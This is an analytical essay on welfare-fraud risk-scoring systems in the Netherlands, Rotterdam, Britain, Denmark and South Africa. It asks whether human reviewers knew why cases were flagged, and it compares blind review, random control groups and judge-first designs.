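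An officer may find the right answer but have nowhere in the software to record it. Suppose she reads Keller's payslips, sees that the pay is four-weekly and clears the flag, but her screen has only a "no overpayment" button and no field for the pay cycle. The following April, two of Keller's paydays again fall in one month. If only the date of the last check has changed, Keller's claim scores 12, just enough for another flag, and the next officer has to find the payslips again.

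## Welfare fraud flags that officials could not explain

Marta Keller's officer at least knows that the flag alleges an overpayment. Some European welfare offices have had staff check people whom software had picked out, without telling the staff what was supposed to be wrong. The remedy depends on why the staff did not know. If the office had a reason and did not pass it on, a better screen would solve the problem. If nobody could give a reason, the office needs a different model or contract. If the official never asked, the remedy is training and time.

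### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Netherlands pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and calculates the final amount after the year ends. In 2013, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority began using a "risk classification model" to choose which applications its staff should check by hand. The most detailed account of this selection is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

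The office trained the model on correct and incorrect past applications. The model used several dozen features, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. A scorecard gave points for each feature, and the total became a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month the office scored all the applications and sent staff the 100 with the highest scores. The office also described the rule differently, saying that staff in principle checked every application above 0.8 and then the highest scores below that.

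The employee who received an application couldn't see which features had produced its score. The tax authority confirmed in writing that the employee didn't know why the system had selected a case. This is strong evidence because the authority had no obvious motive to invent something so embarrassing. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports the same thing but cites the regulator, so it isn't independent evidence.

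The office had the reasons for the flags, and staff lacked them mainly because the office didn't share them with staff. The regulator obtained eight of the model's scorecards, dated from 2016 to 2019. A scorecard is close to a points system that people can read, so anyone with the scorecard and the application could have listed the features that added the most points. When the government published the model in November 2021, the documents included a 30-page description, dated March 2014, of how risk selection worked, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021).

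A junior employee who asked might still not have got a true answer, since even a regulator with legal powers didn't get one at first. In July 2017, the tax authority told the regulator that it didn't use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of the benefits office admitted that the authority's earlier answers had been incorrect or incomplete. By the authority's own account, one of the model's features since 2013 had been whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

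Because the model gave no reasons for its scores, it was also harder for employees to notice that nationality was a feature. Not being Dutch raised the score, though never enough to produce a high score on its own. But a foreign applicant's entitlement depended on living in the country lawfully, and the model had no feature for that. An employee who saw "not a Dutch citizen" in a list of reasons could have checked the residence permit and moved on, or could have objected to the feature. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that using the feature was unlawful and discriminatory. Computable reports that the regulator later fined the finance minister, who was responsible for the tax authority, €2.75 million over the authority's handling of nationality data.

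However, staff could see the applicant's nationality in the benefits system while they did the check. Staff who had to guess why an application had been flagged might have assumed nationality was the reason, much as caseworkers in Douglas County guessed at the reasons for the scores they saw.

### What parents had to prove

Being selected for a check could harm a family before anyone had found a mistake. Dienst Toeslagen, as the benefits office is now called, says it delayed payment on new applications during the check but kept paying the old amount if a parent had reported a change to an existing benefit. Amnesty International's statement that selection immediately suspended payments therefore seems too broad.

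An employee could check the data without contacting the parent, but the office usually also sent a letter asking for evidence. Parents who asked which information was wrong, or which document was missing, often got no answer. Amnesty International says the authority consistently refused to clarify its decisions. The hidden features can't account for all of this, because an employee who rejected a file over a missing contract knew it was missing and could have told the parent.

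The authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefits over a fault as small as a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own share of the costs. A parent who paid €100 too little could have to repay, say, €12,000. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second of two parliamentary inquiries, blames a law that had no hardship clause and left a crucial article unclear.

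If staff had marked a parent as a fraudster and she had to repay more than €3,000, the authority automatically recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence as well, without verifying either. She then lost the right to repay in instalments. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

The first inquiry, by a committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, investigated what ministers had known about the harsh treatment of suspected fraud. In December 2020 it called the result an unprecedented injustice. According to the trade publication Nextens, the committee found that the cabinet, parliament, the ministries, the courts and the tax authority had all failed, and that parents hadn't stood a chance for years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. The second inquiry's report, Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, examined why it could happen. Even after that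 report, members of parliament were still asking for a last attempt to reconstruct how the model had come about, according to a letter from DG Toeslagen (2025).

The model and its missing explanations do not account for the whole scandal. Staff also chose people by hand. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They knew why they had selected these people, but the reason was a bad one. The benefits office later compared applications selected by the model with others that staff had checked, and found no sign that staff had treated the first group more harshly. The rule that turned a small fault into a huge debt applied to both groups, and showing staff a list of the model's features would not have changed it.

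### Rotterdam's 315 factors

Rotterdam used a fraud model from 2017 to 2021 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over development in 2018. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the system with the magazine WIRED. Its *Methodology* describes a model with 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Each year the city investigated about a thousand of the highest-scoring people, along with others it chose at random, after tips, or by category, such as single men in a certain neighbourhood.

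The journalists contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam shared its code. The city eventually gave them the trained model too. It refused to release the training data, but then sent a web page of charts whose source code contained real records. With these materials, the journalists could change a person's details and see the effect on the score, which is the ability that workers in Allegheny County wanted most.

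In Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), they start with a typical 30-year-old man. He ranks 16,815th on a list where the riskiest person is last, and everyone above 27,000 may face an investigation. They then turn him into an invented single mother called Sara:

| Change | Places closer to an investigation | New rank |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 | 21,357 |
| Two children | 2,134 | 23,491 |
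| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 26,758 |
| Struggles to pay bills | 1,959 | 28,717 |

These numbers apply to this one path. The trees combine inputs, so being female could raise one person's score and lower another's.

The reconstruction also revealed weaknesses that an investigator would have wanted to know. Fifty-four of the inputs were caseworkers' judgments of people. One was a comment field, which the software converted to 1 if it contained any text and 0 if it was empty, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that their notes went into the fraud score. Youth raised scores more than any other attribute, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have had about 880.

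The city could not have fully explained at least one of the model's inputs to an investigator. The model used a numerical code for a person's native language, and about half the people in the data had the code 0. When the journalists asked what 0 meant, Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, said the city didn't know.

The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If random checks found a breach of the rules in 20 of 100 cases, for example, the model's choices would have contained about 30, and the other 70 people would have been investigated needlessly. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model's predictions "essentially random guessing", which is a slight exaggeration if the 50% figure is right. A "breach" in the training data could also be an honest mistake on a form, so even a correct flag didn't necessarily point to fraud.

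The journalists tested the model on its training data, which didn't represent all the city's welfare recipients. Their tests show that the model ranked mothers and people with poor Dutch as riskier. The journalists couldn't tell whether those groups broke the rules more often, because the city declined to say how often investigators had found breaches in each group.

### What Rotterdam's investigators knew

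The published accounts don't show what investigators saw about a person the model flagged. They may have seen a name, a score or more. Some indirect evidence, including the interviews, suggests that the reasons for a score didn't guide their work. The Rotterdam Court of Audit also found too little coordination between the people who developed the city's algorithms and the staff who used them.

*This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (Pulitzer Center, 2023) includes the account of Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old with a chronic illness. The model selected her for investigation in 2021. Investigators asked her to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. They took more than five months to close the case and found no wrongdoing.

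When Ceelie later entered her details into the reconstructed model, her score started at 0.35, the score of an average person. It rose because she had no plan for finding work, lived outside central Rotterdam, was a woman, had an adult son and was divorced. It fell a little because she had lived in her home for 20 years. Her final score was 0.64, which counted as high risk.

This list would not have given an investigator anything to investigate either. "Divorced woman with a son" isn't an allegation, and confirming every item would not have made Ceelie more or less suspect. But the list might have helped by showing the investigator that the score contained no evidence of hidden income.

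People can also face an unexplained investigation when an algorithm didn't select them. A man whom the article calls Oran received a letter in 2018 saying that the city was investigating him for fraud. The city later pursued him for €6,000 over a loan from a relative, and he didn't clear his name in court until June 2021. He had to request his files to learn that the model hadn't selected him. The city had checked him as one of a group of single men, although his score was also among the highest 15%.

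De Rotte's main answer was that human consultants always assessed the people whom the model flagged and made the final decision about their benefits. The city paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could bias its results. By 2023 the city was choosing people at random instead. It promised to tell people more about why and how it selected them, and de Rotte said that any new model must be easy to explain. Benefit penalties fell from 2,400 in 2019 to 749 in 2021, but the pause alone doesn't explain the drop, because the city also relaxed its rules on gifts from family and friends.

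### Benefit checks by British councils

Many British councils have used software to decide how much evidence someone must provide to get help with rent or council tax, a practice called risk-based verification. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against such systems, reports in *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* that one in three councils used it at one time. Councils bought the software from companies such as the credit reference agency TransUnion and the data firm Xantura.

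The official has to know the claimant's risk level because it determines what to ask for. A low-risk claimant may only have to send copies of documents, while a high-risk claimant has to produce originals and may get a follow-up call or a home visit. The factors in Xantura's model include age, gender, number of children, type of neighbourhood and whether the person has claimed before. The supplier sets the weights and keeps them secret, so an official can't work out why a particular claim is rated high risk.

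Xantura gave some councils short profiles of the claimants at each risk level. High-risk claimants, for instance, were typically couples aged 35 to 54, many of them out of work or working part-time. These profiles describe groups, so an officer dealing with a single woman of 25 can't learn from them what raised her score.

Even a good explanation would have been of limited use, because officers couldn't lower a score that looked too high, although they could raise one in some circumstances. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, officers lacked causal power as much as knowledge.

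Big Brother Watch also found that many councils didn't understand how the profiling worked. This was partly because the weights were secret, but the councils, as customers, could have asked for a clearer account before signing. The group doesn't say how many councils it means or whether they asked, so this evidence is weaker than the Dutch tax authority's admission about its own staff.

### Copenhagen's discarded flags

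In Denmark, a data-mining unit in the national benefits administration flags possible fraud, and local authorities decide how to respond. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Copenhagen selects only 13% of the unit's flagged cases for further investigation.

The head of the unit, Annika Jacobsen, asked whether it really violates citizens' rights to be "in the stomach of the machine". If Copenhagen's staff drop a case before they contact anyone, the person may never notice the flag, but the unit has still combined a great deal of private data to produce it. The 13% figure doesn't show what the staff saw or whether they dropped the right cases. They may have recognised the bad flags from a stated reason, checked the files themselves, or lacked the time to investigate more.

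Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) discusses Denmark, France, Sweden and six other countries. Amnesty considers human review an insufficient safeguard and calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration.

### South Africa's automatic refusals

In South Africa, people who are refused a grant, rather than flagged for fraud, also have to disprove a conclusion that software reached. About 8 million people receive the Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 (about US$23) a month. Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else.

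Unlike an unexplained score, "You received R700 in March" is a clear reason, and an official could have tested it by checking where the money came from. But the regulations often treated the automated result as final, so applicants might have no official to whom they could explain the R700. They could appeal only online.

The organisations that challenged the system in court say that its databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If a third of the appealed refusals were wrong, about 330 of every 1,000 appeals should have succeeded, not 10. These figures come from one side of the case, and the two percentages may not describe the same group of people.

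In January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the judges asked whether an online-only system excluded people without phones or internet access, while the Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had still not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

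The table shows how much these accounts establish about the official in each system.

| System | What the official was told | Could the official have found out more? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefit | No reason for the high score | Only from colleagues with the scorecard |
| Rotterdam | Not established | Not fully, because the city couldn't explain one of the inputs |
| British councils | The risk level, and sometimes a group profile | Not from the software, because the weights were secret |
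| Copenhagen | Not established | Not established |
| South Africa | Often no official made the decision | Bank records could show where a deposit came from |

Whether front-line staff asked for the reasons behind the flags is the least documented part of the case. It would be unfair to assume either that they didn't care or that they asked and were refused.

### How an unexplained flag widens the check

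An official who knows why an application was flagged knows what to check and when to stop. Suppose a Dutch application stands out because the childcare centre is 90 kilometres from the family's home. The official asks why, learns that the mother works near the centre, and closes the case. If the official knows only that the application is high-risk, she can't use any document to rule out the problem, because she doesn't know what it is. She has to check everything, or whatever is easiest to check, such as signatures, payment dates and gifts on a bank statement.

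The more requirements an official checks, the more likely she is to find a fault. Suppose a benefit has 20 requirements, and an honest family has a 3% chance of a small fault in each, independently of the others. An official who checked all 20 would find at least one fault in 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%, of honest families. Under the Dutch rules, a family could lose the whole benefit over a single fault.

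A wide check can also make a useless flag look accurate. If the software picked 100 honest families at random and staff found a fault in 46 of their applications, the office could report that almost half the flags were right. It might then add those 46 to the training data as examples of incorrect applications, and the next version would be trained to flag similar families. The Dutch office kept training its model on new examples of correct and incorrect applications, but it is unclear how far this distorted the scores. To find out, the office would have had to check a random sample of applications just as thoroughly and compare the results.

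A flagged Dutch parent was in a worse position than someone facing a false but specific accusation. People who received a Robodebt demand at least had an amount to dispute. The Dutch parent could send the office every document she had and still not know whether they addressed the suspicion. When the official then found that a signature was missing, that became the reason, although it may have had nothing to do with the score.

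### Does a flag need a reason if it only starts an inquiry?

Officials often reply that a flag doesn't determine the outcome of a case. Dienst Toeslagen stresses that employees, not the model, always decided whether someone was entitled to a benefit, and de Rotte said much the same about Rotterdam. This argument has some merit, because welfare offices have to choose whom to check and may ask any claimant for proof of income. An official who doesn't know what the software detected may also assess the file more independently, as the apartment experiments suggest.

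Random checks support the argument less than they seem to. Officials have no particular reason to suspect the people selected, but they can fully explain the selection, because it was made by chance. They can close a case as soon as the usual documents are in order. When a risk flag suggests that something is wrong, the official still has to find out what.

The defence is reasonable if the person loses nothing during the check, the check has a fixed scope, the official can end it, and a small fault has a small consequence. Under the Dutch system, new applicants did lose out during the check, and small faults had disastrous consequences. In Rotterdam, a mother whom the model ranked as high risk brought the wrong bank statements to an interview, and investigators suspended her benefits until she sent the right ones two days later. British council officers couldn't lower the level of checking.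 Copenhagen comes closest to meeting the conditions, since its staff drop most of the flags.

According to Big Brother Watch, only 34% of full reviews lead to a changed payment, even among the housing benefit claims that the UK's welfare department rates as riskiest. If the other two-thirds of those reviewed were receiving the right amount, much of the system's effect is the burden of the inquiry itself.

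Whether a reason would help depends on what kind it is. Amnesty International distinguishes risk profiling, which relies on a person's resemblance to a group, from acting on concrete signs of what an individual has done. Keller's flag rests partly on a concrete discrepancy between her recorded and declared earnings for May. The officer can ask her why the recorded figure was higher, and she can answer with two payslips. If the officer does not ask, Keller might send her rental contract and twelve months of bank statements, and the officer might still not notice the dates of her paydays.

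The actual reason for a score like Ceelie's is that investigators had found more breaches among people who resembled her. She can't disprove that, because it may well be true. Telling the official this would make it clearer that the score isn't evidence against her, but it wouldn't give either of them anything to check. If an office uses such scores at all, it would do better to treat the people selected like a random sample, asking everyone for the same short list of documents and continuing their payments unless those documents reveal a problem.

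## Hiding the score or the reason from the reviewer on purpose

Some offices deliberately hide a score from their reviewers so that it can't sway them, much as a doctor assessing patients in a blinded trial doesn't know who took the drug and who took a placebo. DWP, the UK's welfare department, reviews some requests for advances on Universal Credit this way. Its staff, like the Dutch benefits staff, don't know why a case has reached them, but DWP regards this as a safeguard.

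### Which model the practice belongs to

In 2021, the campaign group Foxglove and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating an algorithm used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which they suspected of unfairly targeting disabled people. Three years later, Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reported that caseworkers don't see the risk score and receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases.

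Foxglove doesn't name the algorithm, but its description closely matches the advances model in DWP's transparency record of December 2025. DWP withholds the risk rating and the source of the referral from staff, and it mixes the high-risk requests with others from a control group. Staff can read all the relevant information about each request.

Foxglove's description doesn't exactly match the record. Foxglove describes a score for everyone who claims a benefit and a human review of every case, but the record covers only advances, some of which DWP approves automatically. Foxglove probably described the advances model too broadly, since that was the only machine-learning model DWP had in live use at scale in July 2025.

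DWP has several other ways of choosing whom to check. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) pieced together many of them from 51 freedom-of-information requests, only seven of which DWP answered in full. The barristers' magazine *Counsel* describes another, for housing benefit.

| System | Whose claims | How it selects them |
|---|---|---|
| Advances model | People asking for an advance | Machine learning, plus random cases |
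| Risk Review Team | People already receiving Universal Credit | Matching records from different bodies |
| Targeted Case Review | People already receiving Universal Credit | Automated flags |
| Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative | People receiving housing benefit | Risk scores; councils get a list to review |

The published account of blind review applies only to the first row.

### How blind review and random cases work

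Suppose 10,000 people ask for an advance. A model rates 300 requests as high-risk, and the office adds 300 random requests from the other 9,700. Staff review all 600 without knowing which ones the model rated high-risk. They refuse 45 of the high-risk requests (15%) and 15 of the random ones (5%), so the refusal rate is three times as high for the high-risk group.

Now suppose the model is worthless, and 5% of the requests in each group are fraudulent. Blind reviewers would refuse about 15 in each. Reviewers who saw the words "high risk" might refuse another 30 requests in the high-risk group over weak evidence, such as a blurred document they would normally accept. The office would again count 45 refusals against 15 and wrongly conclude that the model was three times as good as chance. The next version might then learn from those refusals, as in the Dutch example.

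The random cases also let the office estimate how many frauds the model misses. If 5% of the 9,700 other requests are fraudulent, the model has missed 485 frauds and found only 45. The estimate is rough, because with a sample of 300 the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 800. An office that checked only flagged requests could not make this estimate.

Blind reviewers still make mistakes. Suppose they catch 80% of frauds and wrongly refuse 4% of honest people. If the true fraud rates were 20% in the high-risk group and 5% in the random one, they would refuse about 58 and 23 requests respectively. The model would look about 2.5 times as good as chance, when the true figure would be four times.

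Mistakes that the staff and the model share can make the model look more accurate than it is. DWP trained its model on the outcomes of past requests. If staff have long been too suspicious of one kind of document, the model may learn to select people who have it, and blind reviewers may keep refusing them.

Random checks also make honest people wait while somebody reads their file. In the example, this happens to 285 of the 300 people chosen at random.

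### What the advances model has achieved

DWP's permanent secretary, its most senior official, told MPs in December 2025 that staff had rejected about 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). That is at most about £700 per rejection, not far from the average advance of about £570. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* estimates similar savings of £4.4 million since May 2022.

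In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) calculates that the rejections equal less than 0.2% of the number of advances paid. When a sister publication of his outlet asked whether the tool saved more than it cost, DWP didn't say.

These small savings are consistent with DWP's finding that the model is about three times as effective as random selection. A model can do much better than chance and still find few frauds, as in the example above, particularly if it refers few people.

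Schofield argues that the department's controls as a whole have indirectly prevented much more fraud. Auditors had estimated losses of £100 million to £150 million over 18 months before the controls. DWP's estimate for 2024–25 is between zero and £60 million. The fall is probably real, but DWP now uses a wider definition of this fraud and infers the amount from its general fraud statistics.

DWP has to infer the amount because, Schofield writes, it has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances. This is odd, since DWP already sends random requests to its reviewers. Perhaps this control group is too small, or a quick check before payment isn't thorough enough to measure fraud. Outsiders can't do the calculation because DWP withholds the scale on which it uses the model.

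None of these results shows whether hiding the score improves decisions. That would require a comparison with staff who could see it.

### Suspended claims

In January 2022, the MP Kate Osamor told Parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria. DWP had suspended their benefits while its Risk Review Team examined their claims. She complained that little information about the team was public. According to figures she later obtained, which Currie and Spring cite, DWP had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 of them.

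The advances model can't have caused the suspensions that Osamor described. It went live in May 2022 and assesses requests for advances, while the Risk Review Team matches data on claims already in payment. The reinstatement figure of about 4% doesn't show that the other 96% were fraudulent, because some people may not have replied in time and some reviews may still have been open.

Later complaints blamed machine learning for suspensions that affected some nationalities more than others. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into them. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says that DWP showed it confidential evidence that nationality isn't a factor in the advances model, and that the IMA then closed the case. The evidence is reassuring about direct use of nationality,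 but other features can still lead a model to refer foreign nationals more often, as DWP's own fairness figures suggest. The evidence also leaves open how data matching affects foreign nationals.

According to *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, DWP has stopped routinely suspending claims that its AI flags, after feedback from claimants and elected representatives. The article doesn't name the system. If payments continue during the review, a mistaken flag does much less harm, regardless of what the reviewer can see.

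### Case reviews and the model now in testing

Targeted Case Reviews affect many more people than the rejected advances do. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, Big Brother Watch expects more than two million Universal Credit recipients to be reviewed by the end of the decade, and objects that DWP demands documents with minimal explanation. One man told the group that the demands had put him under "psychological strain", made worse by not knowing the reason for them. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports a complaint by a woman whom DWP reviewed repeatedly even though it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

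These are individual accounts, but most reviewed claims are correct. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, while DWP had expected 24%.

DWP is testing an AI model to choose claims for these reviews, with staff still making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), published in November. A month earlier, a minister said that DWP doesn't use AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). Both statements can be true because DWP doesn't regard a claim review as a fraud investigation, though a claimant who has to send in documents may not see much difference.

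Better selection could spare many people a review. DWP now finds 200 incorrect claims in every 1,000 reviews (20%). If a model raised that rate to 30%, DWP could find the same number in about 670 reviews.

### What a blind reviewer can't do

Like the Dutch officials, a blind reviewer has to guess what to check. Suppose an incorrect claim has one error, equally likely to concern earnings, savings, rent, a partner or time abroad, and the reviewer has time to check two of these topics. If she chooses at random, she finds 40% of the errors. If a note names the right topic 80% of the time, and she checks the named topic and one other at random, she finds 85%.

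A note like this doesn't have to include a score. Currie and Spring list four other models that DWP has piloted, for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing and undeclared savings. If the housing model flagged a claim, DWP could tell the reviewer to check the housing costs without telling her the score. The word "check" might still make her suspicious, but DWP could also include topics with randomly selected cases.

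Blind reviewers also can't report the model's mistakes. An employee who cleared one 60-year-old after another wouldn't know that a model had selected them, so she couldn't warn anyone that it was wrong about older people. DWP discovered that problem from a year of statistics. The transparency record lists no required training for using the model, so reviewers are unlikely to learn about it that way.

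Hiding the score also doesn't hide the fact that requests were selected for review. In the invented example, staff refuse 60 of the 600 requests they review, or 10%, although only about 5% of all requests are fraudulent, so they would have some reason to be suspicious of any request they review. If the office had added 30 random requests instead of 300, staff would refuse 14%. DWP's record doesn't give the actual proportion. Staff may also guess the score from the file, as caseworkers in Douglas County did for fun.

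DWP's algorithm affects which files caseworkers review, though it may well not influence how they read them. Foxglove concluded that it doesn't influence the outcome of a review, but if the model refers one group more often and staff wrongly refuse 4% of the honest people they check, more honest people in that group will lose their advances.

The claimant may also want an explanation, and Counsel notes that benefits regulations let people get a written one for any decision they have a right to appeal. A blind reviewer can explain a refusal from the evidence in the file, but she can't explain why she was reviewing that file. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that people should know when an automated tool plays a part in a decision about them. DWP would have to tell them that separately from the reviewer's explanation.

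### Judging first and seeing the output second

A reviewer can also record her own judgement before seeing the output. The third apartment-pricing experiment suggested that this might help, but every participant judged first, so it didn't test the effect of the order.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?*. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI. They saw its findings either from the start or only after entering a provisional answer. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also considered it less useful. Answering first didn't make them take longer.

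Having reviewers judge a case before they see the algorithm's output seems to change how readily they accept that output (response bias) more than it improves their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones (sensitivity). If so, it would help when reviewers trust the system too much and do harm when they trust it too little.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report a more favourable result in *To Trust or to Think*. Their experiment with 199 people tested three designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, including one that had them decide before seeing it. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so staff in an office that adopted one might click through the first step without thinking.

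Asking for the reviewer's judgement first also makes disagreement informative. Suppose an officer and a model are each right in 80% of cases and make their mistakes independently. They agree in 68% of cases and are right in 94% of those. In the other 32%, each is right half the time, so a second officer's review is most useful in those cases. If the first officer sees the output before deciding and tends to copy it, she and the model will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right.

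The benefit would be smaller in practice because some cases are hard for both people and models, so their mistakes overlap. The office would also have to send disagreements to a second officer automatically. In the X-ray study, radiologists who had answered first were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

### Which aims suit which design

Hiding the score makes most sense when an office wants to measure how well its model performs or collect decisions for training the next one. Both require a random comparison group and judgements that the score hasn't influenced. Hiding the score can also suit a short, fixed check that staff can do well from the file alone, provided that the person the file is about loses little while waiting.

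Full access is better when the main aim is correcting individual errors, especially if the relevant fact is hard to find or the data may be wrong. An officer reviewing Marta Keller's claim blind, with 12 minutes to do it, would have no particular reason to look at her paydays in May and couldn't tell anyone that the software had misread them. Asking officers for their own judgement before showing them the output works best when they have information that the model lacks and the office has time to resolve disagreements.

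An office can use more than one design. Keller's city could give most of its officers the inputs, the reasons and the payslips, and set aside 200 flagged claims and 200 random ones each year for a few officers to review blind. If they found that 60% of the 200 flags were right, the true rate would probably be between 53% and 67%. These officers would also need the payslips and enough time to read them, or they might confirm the flag on a claim like Keller's.
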